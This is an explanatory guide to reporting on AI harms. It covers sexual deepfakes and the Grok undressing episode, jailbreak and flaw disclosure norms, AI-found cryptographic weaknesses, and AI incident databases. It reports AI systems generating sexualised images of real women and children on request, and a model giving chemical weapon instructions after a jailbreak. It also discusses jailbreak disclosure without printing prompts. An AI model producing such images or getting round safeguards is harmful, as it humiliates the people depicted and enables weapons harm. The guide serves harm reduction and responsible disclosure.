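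The break-even rule for corrections gives a different answer for a fake sexual image than for the bribery clip. A story about the clip that created no false belief and did only slight harm in other ways could be worth publishing once 5% of readers had seen the fake. A story about a sexual image does a lot of harm even if it creates no false belief, and the correction does little good, because learning that the image is fake relieves little of the humiliation. Once the harm per reader exceeds the good done for each person who has already seen the image, the threshold passes 100%, and the story does more harm than good however far the image has spread.

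Editors can reduce the harm to a person depicted in a fake by leaving out who they are and what the image shows. They can still report on the maker, the platform that carried the image, or the law that failed to stop it.

### Naming and identifying the person

The safest rule is to leave out the person's name unless she has agreed to its use. The 19th (2024) reports that some survivors withdraw from online life completely, and that images attached to a name can make job applications impossible. A headline that puts a woman's name beside the word "deepfake" can also lead readers to the images. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites an audit by the researcher Genevieve Oh, who ran 6,000 Google searches about 100 public figures. Of the searches that combined a name with "deepfake", 99.69% returned a site for sexual deepfakes on the first page.

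Consent has to be specific. A woman may agree to an interview but not to her photograph, or to her name but not to a description of the images. She should also know that other outlets may copy the story and that it may stay online for years. Some countries bar the press from identifying victims of sexual offences, so the editor needs to check whether the ban covers synthetic images.

Leaving out a schoolgirl's name often fails to hide her identity. In a school with 1,000 pupils in five year groups, half of them girls, a report about a girl in the fourth year leaves about 100 candidates. Adding that she swims for the county may leave two. Readers can also identify her by combining reports, for example if one newspaper names the boy who made the images and another says that he targeted his former girlfriend. Editors should therefore agree with competitors on which details to omit. When the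 story is the school's failure to act, the newspaper can name the school and say almost nothing about the girl.

Possessing sexual images of children is a crime in the UK, as the online safety charity Internet Matters points out, so a reporter who finds a sexual fake of a child should tell the police or a hotline and not save a copy as evidence. INHOPE, a network of such hotlines, objects to the phrase "child pornography" because "pornography" mostly describes consenting adults. The campaign group UltraViolet argues that "deepfake porn" minimises abuse. In *Guiding the Narrative*, the National Domestic Violence Hotline prefers "sexually explicit digital forgeries" to "deepfake", which comes from the username of a man who distributed such images. Few readers know the Hotline's phrase, so "sexual deepfake" is a reasonable compromise if the story also calls it abuse.

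### Describing the images

Readers rarely need to know what a sexual fake shows beyond the fact that it is sexual. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* named ten women, mostly entertainers, whom users of the chatbot Grok had targeted. It also described the image of one, a deputy prime minister. The article could instead have reported that the targets included senior politicians and well-known singers. It also reported that two posts showing children were still online. That exposed the platform's failure to remove them, but also told anyone looking for such images that they could be found.

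Publishing the wording of a prompt can also do harm, because it shows readers how to make similar fakes. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) quoted two prompts that users had given Grok, though a paraphrase would have told readers as much. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, withheld images of children and teenagers "to minimize harms" but printed some of the prompts that had produced them.

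The guidelines on reporting rape in *Beyond the Headlines* (2025), hosted by the British press regulator IPSO, apply by analogy to reporting on people depicted in fakes. Editors should choose neutral pictures or none, consider closing the comments, and end with details of support services. For synthetic images, one useful service is Stop NCII, which creates a digital fingerprint of an intimate image so that participating platforms can block copies.

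### How people find the tools

Journalists who cover the trade in these images also have to decide whether to name the software. At least 181 websites let people turn photographs of real people into sexual images, according to ISD's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026). Together they drew more than 40 million visitors a month, although that total probably counts people who use several sites more than once. The ten busiest received 161 million visits between December 2025 and February 2026.

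| How visitors arrived | Visits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, usually by typing the address or using a bookmark | 84.5 million | 52.5% |
| Unpaid search results | 40.3 million | 25.0% |
| Links on other websites | 26.0 million | 16.1% |
| Social media | 5.8 million | 3.6% |
| Display advertising | 4.4 million | 2.7% |

Over half of the visits came directly, mostly from people who presumably already knew the address. ISD's figures do not show where they learned it. A news story that names a tool could therefore help its owner even without a link. Articles that promote and link to such tools rank among the top results on Google, Bing and Yahoo, and ISD found one on a crochet website.

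The owners also pay for word of mouth. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) examined 3,683 Reddit posts that mentioned commercial apps of this kind and found that about two thirds of the users who mentioned an app had also shared a referral link. According to ISD, one website says it has paid more than $2.6 million in commissions. A newspaper that names an app gives its owners publicity they normally pay for.

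Some evidence suggests that critical attention to deepfake tools increases interest in them. Puglielli and Craanen (2025), in *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online*, tracked mentions of an early app on a 4chan board where people request sexual images. Mentions peaked at 4,705 in the week after an article about the app in June 2019. In August 2021, Google searches for a different tool jumped when the British MP Maria Miller called for a ban on it. Advertisers also put the names of defunct tools in their posts to attract people who remember them, so a name made famous by the press can still draw users after the tool shuts down.

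However, the 2019 app came out in the same month as the article, and the launch alone could have caused much of the interest. No study appears to have isolated the effect of coverage on searches for these tools or visits to them. Researchers could estimate it by comparing the change in a tool's traffic after an article named it with the change over the same period for similar tools that the press had not named.

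Until someone does, most readers lose little when a report withholds the site's name. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, did not name two forums they studied, because publicity can increase a site's traffic, raise its search ranking and help new users find it. They named 4chan, which was already widely known, and will consider requests from researchers for the other names. In Columbia Journalism Review, Kendra Albert of Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic compares the choice with reporting on stolen credit card numbers, where journalists describe the forum without linking to it.

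### Grok in the winter of 2025 to 2026

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social platform X. When users tag Grok in a public post, its answer appears in the same thread. In December 2025 xAI added image editing, and users began tagging Grok under photographs of women and asking it to undress them. The edited picture appeared beneath the original, where the woman and her followers could see it. Bouchaud found that 97.5% of replies tagging Grok, for any purpose, came from someone other than the author of the original post.

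People used to need one service to create a sexual deepfake and another to publish it. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that Grok combined the two. Editors could not separate the platform from the tool either, so any useful report had to name both.

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that image requests to Grok surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Grok had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days and posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine. Several groups tried to estimate how many of the images were sexual, all using AI models to classify them.

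| Who counted | Sample | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 images, 25 December to 1 January | Anyone in minimal clothing | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images, 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 images, 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 50,041 conversations with images, 19 February to 27 March | Explicit requests to sexualise a real person that Grok fulfilled | 3% |

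Conger and colleagues estimated in the *New York Times* that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, estimated about three million sexualised images in total. Its sample included 101 that appeared to show children, from which it estimated more than 23,000 overall. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds uncertainty.

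The counts from December and January are based only on what the pictures showed, so they can include edits people requested of pictures of themselves. Fontana and colleagues counted requests as well as pictures, so the drop from 65% to 3% does not measure the effect of X's restrictions. Fontana and colleagues' figure could be slightly low, because they could not retrieve the images from 1,436 conversations, some of which X may have removed as abusive.

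Attention clearly increased use in this case, starting with Musk's. ISD counted more than 428,000 requests to change a woman's clothing or appearance between November 2025 and the start of April, most of them from the end of December to 11 January, when media attention also peaked. Coverage of sexual deepfakes in ISD's sample rose from 3,307 posts in December to 18,510 in January. But Indicator, a publication about online deception, cites an estimate by the detection company Copyleaks that Grok was already producing about one such image a minute on 31 December. News coverage probably did not start the surge, though more people may have learned from it what Grok would do. X restricted the feature while the story was still growing, which makes the effect of the coverage even harder to isolate.

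The publicity brought results. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations, and several countries banned Grok. On 8 January X limited image creation to paying users, and about a week later it said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. X had a reason to resist, because its head of product had just announced record engagement on the platform.

The restrictions did not cover every version of Grok, and they did not fully work on X. ISD thought Grok had stopped producing the images, but Fontana and colleagues found 1,526 conversations between February and March in which it fulfilled a request for one. In 57, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Of the 839 users involved, 170 made repeated requests and accounted for 56% of the cases, and nine users accounted for a fifth of the cases.

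Journalists could also have been clearer about who was responsible. On 3 January, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a post from Grok's account about "lapses in safeguards" as if Grok had made the statement. Reporters need an answer from xAI itself, because a chatbot's output is not a company's admission. xAI did not respond to Conger and colleagues.

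### What naming a company can achieve

Not reporting on these businesses also has drawbacks. Parents can't look for an app if newspapers don't name it, and victims may not learn that others are suing the same company. Publicity has also led to tools being removed from sale. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, identified 55 apps on Google Play and 47 on Apple's App Store that could undress women in photographs. Apple and Google removed most of them. In April the group found that nearly 40% of the apps in the top results for relevant searches could still make such images, according to Tech Newsday's *Apple, Google search tools flagged for surfacing “nudify” deepfake apps* (2026). By June, ISD found no apps in either store that openly advertised this purpose.

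Naming Apple and Google put pressure on them without advertising any app, but an app's hidden owner is much harder to embarrass. In TechCrunch's *A New Jersey lawsuit shows how hard it is to fight deepfake*, a lawyer from a Yale Law School clinic describes trying to sue the operators of one app, whose company is in the British Virgin Islands. Both app stores and most social platforms had already banned the app, but people could still use it, and the lawyers struggled to find the defendants. The lawsuit had to name the app, but a news report about the case could leave it out and still name the court, the clinic and the app stores.

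Reporters can also act against a site without publishing its name. In 2021, HuffPost contacted the company hosting a site that had received more than 38 million hits that year, and the company cut the site off. HuffPost's *A Powerful New Deepfake Tool Has Digitally Undressed Thousands Of Women* did not identify the site. The same year, MIT Technology Review's *A horrifying new AI app swaps women into porn videos with* did not name, quote or show another service. That service went offline the next day, according to Input's *Activists deplatformed a deepfake porn app, but others remain*.

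The site HuffPost reported soon came back, a problem for every kind of takedown. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied three other forums after a large site for sexual deepfakes closed in May 2025, a week after the US House passed a bill against publishing such images. They used activity in other pornographic sections of each forum to estimate how many sexual deepfakes users would have posted if the site had stayed open. Posting stayed at or above that estimate on all three forums. But the study did not measure how much activity disappeared with the closed site, so the total may still have fallen. Better AI tools could also have increased posting over the same months.

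In most stories, it makes sense to name the companies that can act, such as the app store, web host or social platform, but not the tool used to make the fake. Reporters can give the tool's name privately to regulators, schools and lawyers who ask.

### Journalists whose faces others use

Reporters Without Borders (RSF) found that deepfakes targeted at least 100 journalists in 27 countries between December 2023 and December 2025. Women made up 74% of the cases, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfakes Target Journalists, Especially Women, Worldwide* (2026). RSF considers its total only the visible part of the problem. The total counts journalists rather than fakes, and one journalist may face hundreds of fakes at once.

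Most of the cases are not sexual. RSF says the most common method uses a familiar presenter's face to sell a product or lead viewers to a fraudulent link. Other fakes spread political claims. In September 2025, a manipulated video on Facebook made the Portuguese presenter Pedro Benevides appear to say that his government had conspired with drug companies during the pandemic. Free Press Unlimited's *AI-Driven violence threatens journalists’ safety and press freedom* separately analyzed 58 AI incidents involving journalists and classed five as sexual deepfakes.

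RSF's *Dealing with Deepfakes (2/3)* (2026) recommends four steps for a journalist who discovers a fake of herself:

1. *Warn the public*: she tells people that a fake is circulating, in a clear and factual message.
2. *Protect herself*: she hands her social media accounts to someone she trusts and turns off notifications if necessary.
3. *Document the attack*: she or a helper saves the file, the account name, the date and the exact address, and checks whether it was a paid advertisement, because payments leave a trail.
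4. *Report it*: she asks the platform to remove the fake and contacts the authorities where the law allows.

Warning the public first makes sense for a scam, because viewers may lose money and the presenter's denial is believable when she is not answering an accusation. She can say "I never advertise investments", which also covers the next fake and doesn't give anyone a clip to look for. With a political fake like the Portuguese one, she has to consider how many of her followers have seen it, as an editor would.

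When a fake is sexual or humiliating, the order should change so that the woman depicted can have it removed before she decides whether to speak publicly. A public warning may send her own followers to look for it and show her harassers that they have hurt her. She may still want to speak, especially if colleagues have seen the images. RSF's advice to save copies in public web archives is unsuitable here, because those copies stay available after the original is gone. A private copy held by a lawyer or trusted colleague is safer, unless the images show a child.

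Platforms may be slow to remove fakes. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which researchers reported non-consensual sexual images to X. X removed none of the images reported as abuse within three weeks, but it quickly removed images after copyright complaints. A journalist who owns the photograph used in a fake may therefore have more success with a copyright complaint.

Staying silent can also give harassers what they want. In a UNESCO survey, 45% of women journalists and media workers said online violence made them censor themselves on social media, up from 30% in 2020, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO report warns AI-driven abuse threatens women journalists globally*. An employer can reduce that pressure by speaking on behalf of a targeted journalist. RSF's *Responding to Deepfakes (3/3)* (2026) advises newsrooms to monitor their journalists' names, establish contacts at platforms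 before an attack, train their lawyers, and mark their genuine output so that others can check it.

RSF argues that media coverage of these attacks matters more than people think, because each public case adds to the evidence researchers and lawmakers can use. But a journalist can report her case to RSF for its count without a newspaper publishing her name, and the total of 100 is useful evidence even to readers who do not know who the journalists are.

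## Publishing jailbreaks and other methods of misuse

Most readers lose nothing when a newspaper withholds the name of an app for making sexual deepfakes, but keeping quiet about a flaw in an AI model's safeguards is harder to justify. The developer needs the details to fix the flaw, other developers need them to check their own models, and businesses may have built products that rely on the safeguard. Software security researchers have argued for decades over how to share such details without helping attackers, and most proposals for AI borrow the compromise they reached.

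### Coordinated disclosure in software

In coordinated disclosure, a person who finds a flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it and publishes the details later, on agreed terms.

1. *Private report*: the finder describes the flaw to the software's vendor in enough detail for the vendor to reproduce it.
2. *Acknowledgement*: the vendor confirms that the flaw is real and discusses a publication date. If several vendors' products share the flaw, a coordinator can notify all of them. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has done this since 1988.
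3. *Time to fix*: the finder keeps quiet while the vendor writes a patch. CERT/CC normally allows 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in many companies' software, allows 90.
4. *Publication*: the vendor releases the patch, and the finder or coordinator publishes an advisory so that users know to install it. If the vendor meets the deadline, Project Zero waits another 30 days before giving technical details.

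If the deadline passes without a patch, the finder usually publishes anyway. Without that threat, a vendor could leave the flaw open indefinitely while attackers who had found it themselves kept using it.

Publishing a flaw makes vendors act sooner. In a 2010 study cited in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and colleagues estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

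Publishing can also bring more attacks. In 2012 Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș of the security company Symantec used data from 11 million computers to study software flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. After disclosure, the volume of attacks on these flaws rose by as much as 100,000 times. These flaws were unusual because attackers already had working methods for exploiting them.

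Publishing a flaw immediately reduces the total number of attacks before a patch only if it speeds up the patch by a larger factor than it increases the rate of attacks. Suppose attackers use an unpublished flaw at a steady rate and the vendor takes 100 days on average to patch it. If publication makes a patch 2.5 times as likely on any given day, the average wait falls to 40 days, and total attacks fall only if publication raises the daily number to less than 2.5 times its earlier level. Coordinated disclosure largely avoids this trade-off, because the vendor works to a deadline while most attackers still don't know about the flaw.

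Some risk remains after the patch. In an earlier study, Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Telang found that patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks, but patching a secret one caused attacks to spike and then decline. The patch presumably showed attackers where to look, and many users were slow to install it.

The evidence on exploit code, a working program that uses the flaw, is less clear. In 2020 Jay Jacobs, Sasha Romanosky and colleagues found that attackers had exploited about one in twenty of the flaws published between 2009 and 2018. Public exploit code existed for about one in eight flaws overall and about half of the exploited ones, which implies that attackers exploited about 20% of the flaws with public code and 3% of the others. Some of that gap must arise because attackers and researchers both concentrate on widely used software. About half of the exploited flaws had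 no public code, so withholding it slows some attackers but does not stop the rest.

### Why AI models are harder to fix

A software patch usually removes the flaw, but an AI model responds to the same kind of request in varying ways, so a developer may block the exact jailbreak in a report while close variants still work some of the time. Google has argued that such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and do not suit a disclosure programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) disagree in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, pointing to methods that let developers block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both work on AI safety research, and Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for developers before release.

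Publishing a full method after a partial fix can still increase successful misuse. If the fix stops 80% of attempts but publication multiplies attempts by more than five, more attempts succeed than before the fix. For models that anyone can download, even a complete fix protects only people who install the new version, and someone who wants the old behaviour will keep the old copy.

One flaw can also affect several companies' models. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, so a researcher who tells one company may leave the others exposed. The survey covered 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and a researcher reporting a flaw in several models had to fill in several forms. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the finder had already published the flaw or was about to, although the people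 who receive reports called this critical for deciding what to handle first.

Outside researchers may also lack legal protection. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws. Companies had suspended some researchers' accounts without warning. Researchers had no agreed rules on whether to publish their prompts, and some shared findings only with close contacts. These observations came from the team's informal discussions among themselves and with colleagues, so they don't show how common the problems were. The team asked companies to promise not to sue or suspend people who test models in good faith and follow the company's disclosure rules.

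### What researchers proposed and what companies offer

A group of 34 researchers developed this into a fuller proposal in March 2025. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise its four parts:

- a standard flaw report, which names the system, explains how to reproduce the problem and, for harmful outputs, measures how often they appear
- legal wording that companies can adopt to protect good-faith research
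- bounties for safety flaws as well as security flaws
- a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to every affected company, set a period of secrecy and eventually inform the public

The centre would do for AI what CERT/CC does for software. FLARE-AI, an online form that Longpre and others released in July 2026, is a first step. It produces one report and can send it to several developers, coordinators and databases. At its release, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) described it as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

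Companies have been slow to accept reports of jailbreaks. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 96 had no way to report any kind of flaw. Only 48 mentioned AI risks in their policies. Policies that dealt with particular AI flaws accepted reports of jailbreaks only 27% of the time, compared with 90% for attacks that copy a model.

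Barton-Cooper and Gleave described the largest developers' arrangements in August 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only ones with a specific route for jailbreaks.

| Developer and subject | Who can report a jailbreak | Whether the finder can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, help with cyberattacks | Anyone, without payment | Yes, after agreeing the timing |
| Anthropic, weapons of mass destruction | People accepted onto a paid programme | Only with consent, even after a fix |
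| OpenAI, weapons of mass destruction | People accepted onto a paid programme | A non-disclosure agreement covers all findings |
| Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI | No dedicated route | No agreed terms |

Anthropic opened the first of these routes for its model Claude Fable 5, after an alleged jailbreak led the US government to shut off access to the model within days of its launch. That route also lets people who find jailbreaks tell other affected companies, which the non-disclosure agreements may not allow.

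In October 2025, Barton-Cooper tried to report a jailbreak to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. He emailed its safety address with redacted evidence that its model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Some companies may stay silent for fear of lawsuits, since a record of a known risk could help a plaintiff prove negligence. Barton-Cooper could still pressure the company by publishing its lack of response, which he did without revealing how the jailbreak worked.

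### When publication helps defenders more

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argued that AI researchers had borrowed software security's case for openness without checking whether it suited AI. In its framework, publication helps attackers little if they would have learned the method anyway or lack the skill to use it. It most helps attackers who can use the method but could not have discovered it. Publication helps defenders most when they did not know about the problem, a good fix exists, and the fix can easily reach everyone.

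Software does well on these tests because vendors can often write a patch within weeks and install it automatically over the internet. Locks do badly because fixing them can mean replacing them, which was the only complete remedy for a weakness in hotel and office master-key systems that a researcher published in 2003. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he was following the norms of computer security, the field he had trained in.

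Many misuses of AI resemble the lock case because they exploit ordinary social habits. Shevlane and Dafoe's example is a fraud in which criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and a software patch can't change that. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They considered only security, so the wider benefits of open research could still justify publishing in some of those cases.

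They also rejected the common excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Every researcher in a field can say this, so each should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

The staged release of GPT-2, a text-generating model, had prompted their paper. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 but withheld the largest versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It called this an experiment in responsible disclosure and released larger versions over the following months. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that withholding the model was futile. One of them pointed out that software researchers often delay publication by only about a month.

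However, a delay in disclosing a software flaw ends when the patch is ready. Nobody was writing a patch for GPT-2, so OpenAI could only wait and look for misuse. It released the full model in November 2019, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. The delay may have worked, the fears may have been exaggerated, or misuse may have gone unnoticed.

*Jailbreaks.* A jailbreak is like a software flaw in that a developer running its model on its own servers can change the safeguards for every user at once, so a private report gives the developer nearly everything it needs. Publishing the working prompt helps some independent researchers, but it also lets anyone copy it. Some attackers already share techniques, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. Those attackers gain little from a news story, but many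 readers with less skill and fewer contacts could gain a great deal. The case for publishing that a jailbreak exists, and whether the company has fixed it, is much stronger, because customers and regulators cannot pressure a company over a flaw they don't know about.

*Scams.* No single developer can fix a scam, so millions of possible targets have to protect themselves, and most will learn how from public warnings. Someone who gets a call in a cloned voice, apparently from a relative in trouble who needs money quickly, can protect herself by hanging up and calling the relative's usual number. She does not need to know how the caller obtained the recording, which software copied the voice or how the money left the country. Investigators can send those details privately to the banks, telephone companies and police that may need them. Reports about scams can therefore be frequent and prominent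 as long as they describe what the target experiences.

### How much detail to publish

Researchers can publish a flaw without publishing everything they know about it. The figures in this table are invented.

| Level of detail | Example | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| A weakness exists | "Researchers got past Model X's safeguards" | Users, policymakers and the press |
| Its class and the systems affected | "It affects questions about chemical weapons in three companies' models" | Other developers, and businesses that use the models |
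| Its measured success rate | "The model answered 62 of 100 banned questions before the fix and 4 of 100 after it" | Regulators, customers and researchers who compare models |
| The general method | An account of why the safeguard failed | People who design safeguards, after a fix |
| A working example | The full prompt and the model's answer | The developer and an independent checker, in private |

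Even the lowest level of disclosure can help attackers, because they learn that a search will succeed. Disclosing a jailbreak at this level is still usually safe, since everyone already assumes that AI models have some. Project Zero has disclosed software flaws at this level since July 2025. About a week after it reports a flaw, it announces which product is affected and when the disclosure deadline expires.

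Describing the class of a weakness needs more care. Researchers can usually tell the public which subject was involved, such as questions about chemical weapons, but share the type of trick only with people who build safeguards, because naming it would tell a skilled reader where to start.

Longpre and Appel want flaw reports to include an attack's success rate because it lets people judge a fix without learning how to defeat it. Reports also need to give the sample size, since four successes in 100 tests are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 1% to 10%. The rate also depends on how hard the testers tried.

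Working examples are valuable because they are easy to check. According to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, anyone can run the code for a complete attack and see whether it recovers the secret keys, while a claim to have sped up an attack is much harder to verify. Without a working example, outsiders have to trust whoever announces the flaw. An independent checker can reduce this reliance on trust by testing the example privately and publishing only the result. Barton-Cooper and Gleave similarly propose non-disclosure agreements that would protect full prompts and harmful outputs but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix.

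### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI faced a similar choice about flaws that could affect far more people than a jailbreak. In recent months, researchers testing unreleased models at both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the companies said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's new "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics to withstand future quantum computers. The companies had told the government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose. They withheld the names of the affected algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

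Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing the details put nobody at immediate risk.

The secrecy in December had drawbacks. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’* (2026) reports that, with little information available, people online claimed that common forms of encryption had collapsed or that banks were days from disaster. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged while shares in cybersecurity companies soared.

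Some of the confusion came from timing. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on some post-quantum encryption, which independent cryptographers considered impractical. Two days later the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US government communications, cited private disclosures from AI companies and urged an immediate speed-up of the move to post-quantum encryption. Anyone who assumed that both announcements concerned the same discovery could conclude that post-quantum encryption was broken too. Three days later the joint statement explained that the findings were unrelated. The companies could have said so on the first day without helping any attacker.

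Naming the affected algorithms would be riskier, because it would show attackers what to study as well as showing banks and software companies what to replace first. Most defenders can act without the name, since everyone has to move to post-quantum encryption whichever algorithms are weak. By Shevlane and Dafoe's tests, this favours withholding the method for now. The secrecy may have to last much longer than a software embargo, because the companies do not expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027.

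Officials and researchers also disagree about whether the companies should keep looking for such weaknesses. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work and that it is unclear whether all of them did. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the results.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography, opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems in use, but argues that cryptography is strong because researchers have spent decades openly attacking it. She also thinks nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few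 laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article mentions. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have their own interest in avoiding restrictions, cited her argument in their statement.

Much depends on how soon others would find the same weaknesses. Two companies made such findings independently within months, and VandeHei reports that Google, to a lesser extent, also told the government of unexpectedly fast progress. This supports Goldwasser's position, because any laboratory with comparable models could probably do the same. The risk of theft is a better argument for a pause, because results that haven't been produced can't be stolen.

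The value of more research also depends on which algorithms researchers attack. Organisations already have reason to abandon the older ones, so defenders would learn little they could act on from another attack on those, except how urgently they need to switch. Finding a flaw in the post-quantum standards before the whole internet depends on them would be far more useful. A pause limited to research on the older algorithms would therefore deprive defenders of much less than a general pause.

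### What a news story should include and omit

A reporter covering a jailbreak or an AI scam can describe the danger and the remedy but leave out the method, as editors already do in suicide coverage.

| Part of the story | Jailbreak | AI scam |
|---|---|---|
| Who is at risk | The models and products affected | The people targeted and how scammers contact them |
| How serious it is | The measured success rate, who checked it and what harm it could enable | The number of reports and the money lost, with the source |
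| What to do | Whether the developer knows, and whether it has fixed the flaw | How to check a suspicious call or message, and where to report it |
| What to omit | The prompt, the harmful answer and links to either | The software, how the scammer prepared, and how the money moved |

Screenshots are the most common way reporters accidentally publish a jailbreak. A picture of a chatbot giving a forbidden answer often includes the prompt above it, and blurring may leave enough text for readers to reconstruct the rest. A written description is safer. Naming the person who found the jailbreak gives fair credit, but if the prompt is on their social media account, readers can find it almost as easily from the name as from a link.

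Reporters should not try the jailbreak themselves, because doing so may break the company's terms and a successful test would give them the material the safeguard was meant to block. They can ask an outside specialist to watch the finder reproduce it. They should also ask what the finder gains from publicity, and whether a non-disclosure agreement prevents the finder from discussing other flaws.

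If the developer has not fixed the flaw, the newspaper can hold the story until a date it sets itself, because a company that controls the timing can delay an embarrassing story indefinitely. If the company ignores the report, the newspaper can publish that fact on the set date without describing the method. If the prompt is already spreading widely, waiting protects fewer people, but the newspaper still has no reason to print the prompt.

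A jailbreak story might begin like this:

> Researchers found a way to make Model X answer questions about chemical weapons that it should refuse. They told the company on 3 March, and it changed its safeguards on 20 March. The model answered 62 of 100 such questions before the change and four afterwards. A university laboratory checked the results.

Readers learn that the problem was real, how long the company took, and that some risk remains. If the story left out the four remaining answers, it would repeat the company's claim that the fix was complete.

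A scam story in the *Courier*, the newspaper that covered the mayoral clip, could be just as short:

> A woman in the city lost £4,000 last week to a caller who used a copy of her grandson's voice. He said he had been arrested and begged her not to tell his parents. If a relative rings to ask for money, hang up and call the number you already have for them.

Asking the victim to keep the call secret is part of the scammer's method, but fraudsters did this long before voice cloning, so publishing it teaches them almost nothing. It may also help a grandparent recognise the next scam call.

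## How incident databases record deception

The *Courier*'s warning about the cloned grandson will leave the front page within a day or two, but if somebody submits the story to an AI incident database, it can stay searchable for years. It will sit alongside thousands of other cases that researchers and regulators use to judge which harms are growing. The people who run these databases make some of the same decisions as editors, such as whether a fake deserves an entry and whether to name the person in it. They also publish running totals, which can become news.

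### The main trackers

| Tracker | What it holds | How entries arrive |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database (AIID) | Short accounts of alleged harm or near harm, with the text of the sources | Contributors submit articles, court filings and posts, and editors write the entries |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | News articles about harm or potential harm, grouped by event | A news service supplies the groups, and language models classify them |
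| AIAAIC Repository | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation, with summaries and links | Editors select them from public sources |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | AIID's incidents, sorted by type of risk and severity of harm | From AIID |
| Political Deepfakes Incidents Database | Political deepfakes and cheapfakes, including the media themselves | Researchers collect and describe them |

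In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found that 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and that most of these contributors submit articles they happen to read. One contributor who sets up a news alert for "deepfake" can raise the number of deepfake entries even if the number of deepfakes hasn't changed.

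The monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) when AIID held 1,460 incidents. Part of the difference comes from how the monitor handles news. It processes articles in a four-day window, so a fake that newspapers debunk on Monday and return to a week later can become two incidents. It also takes in trend stories that describe no particular event.

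Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, removed reports without actual harm and merged duplicates across AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor. This left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026, of which 6,129 came only from the OECD.

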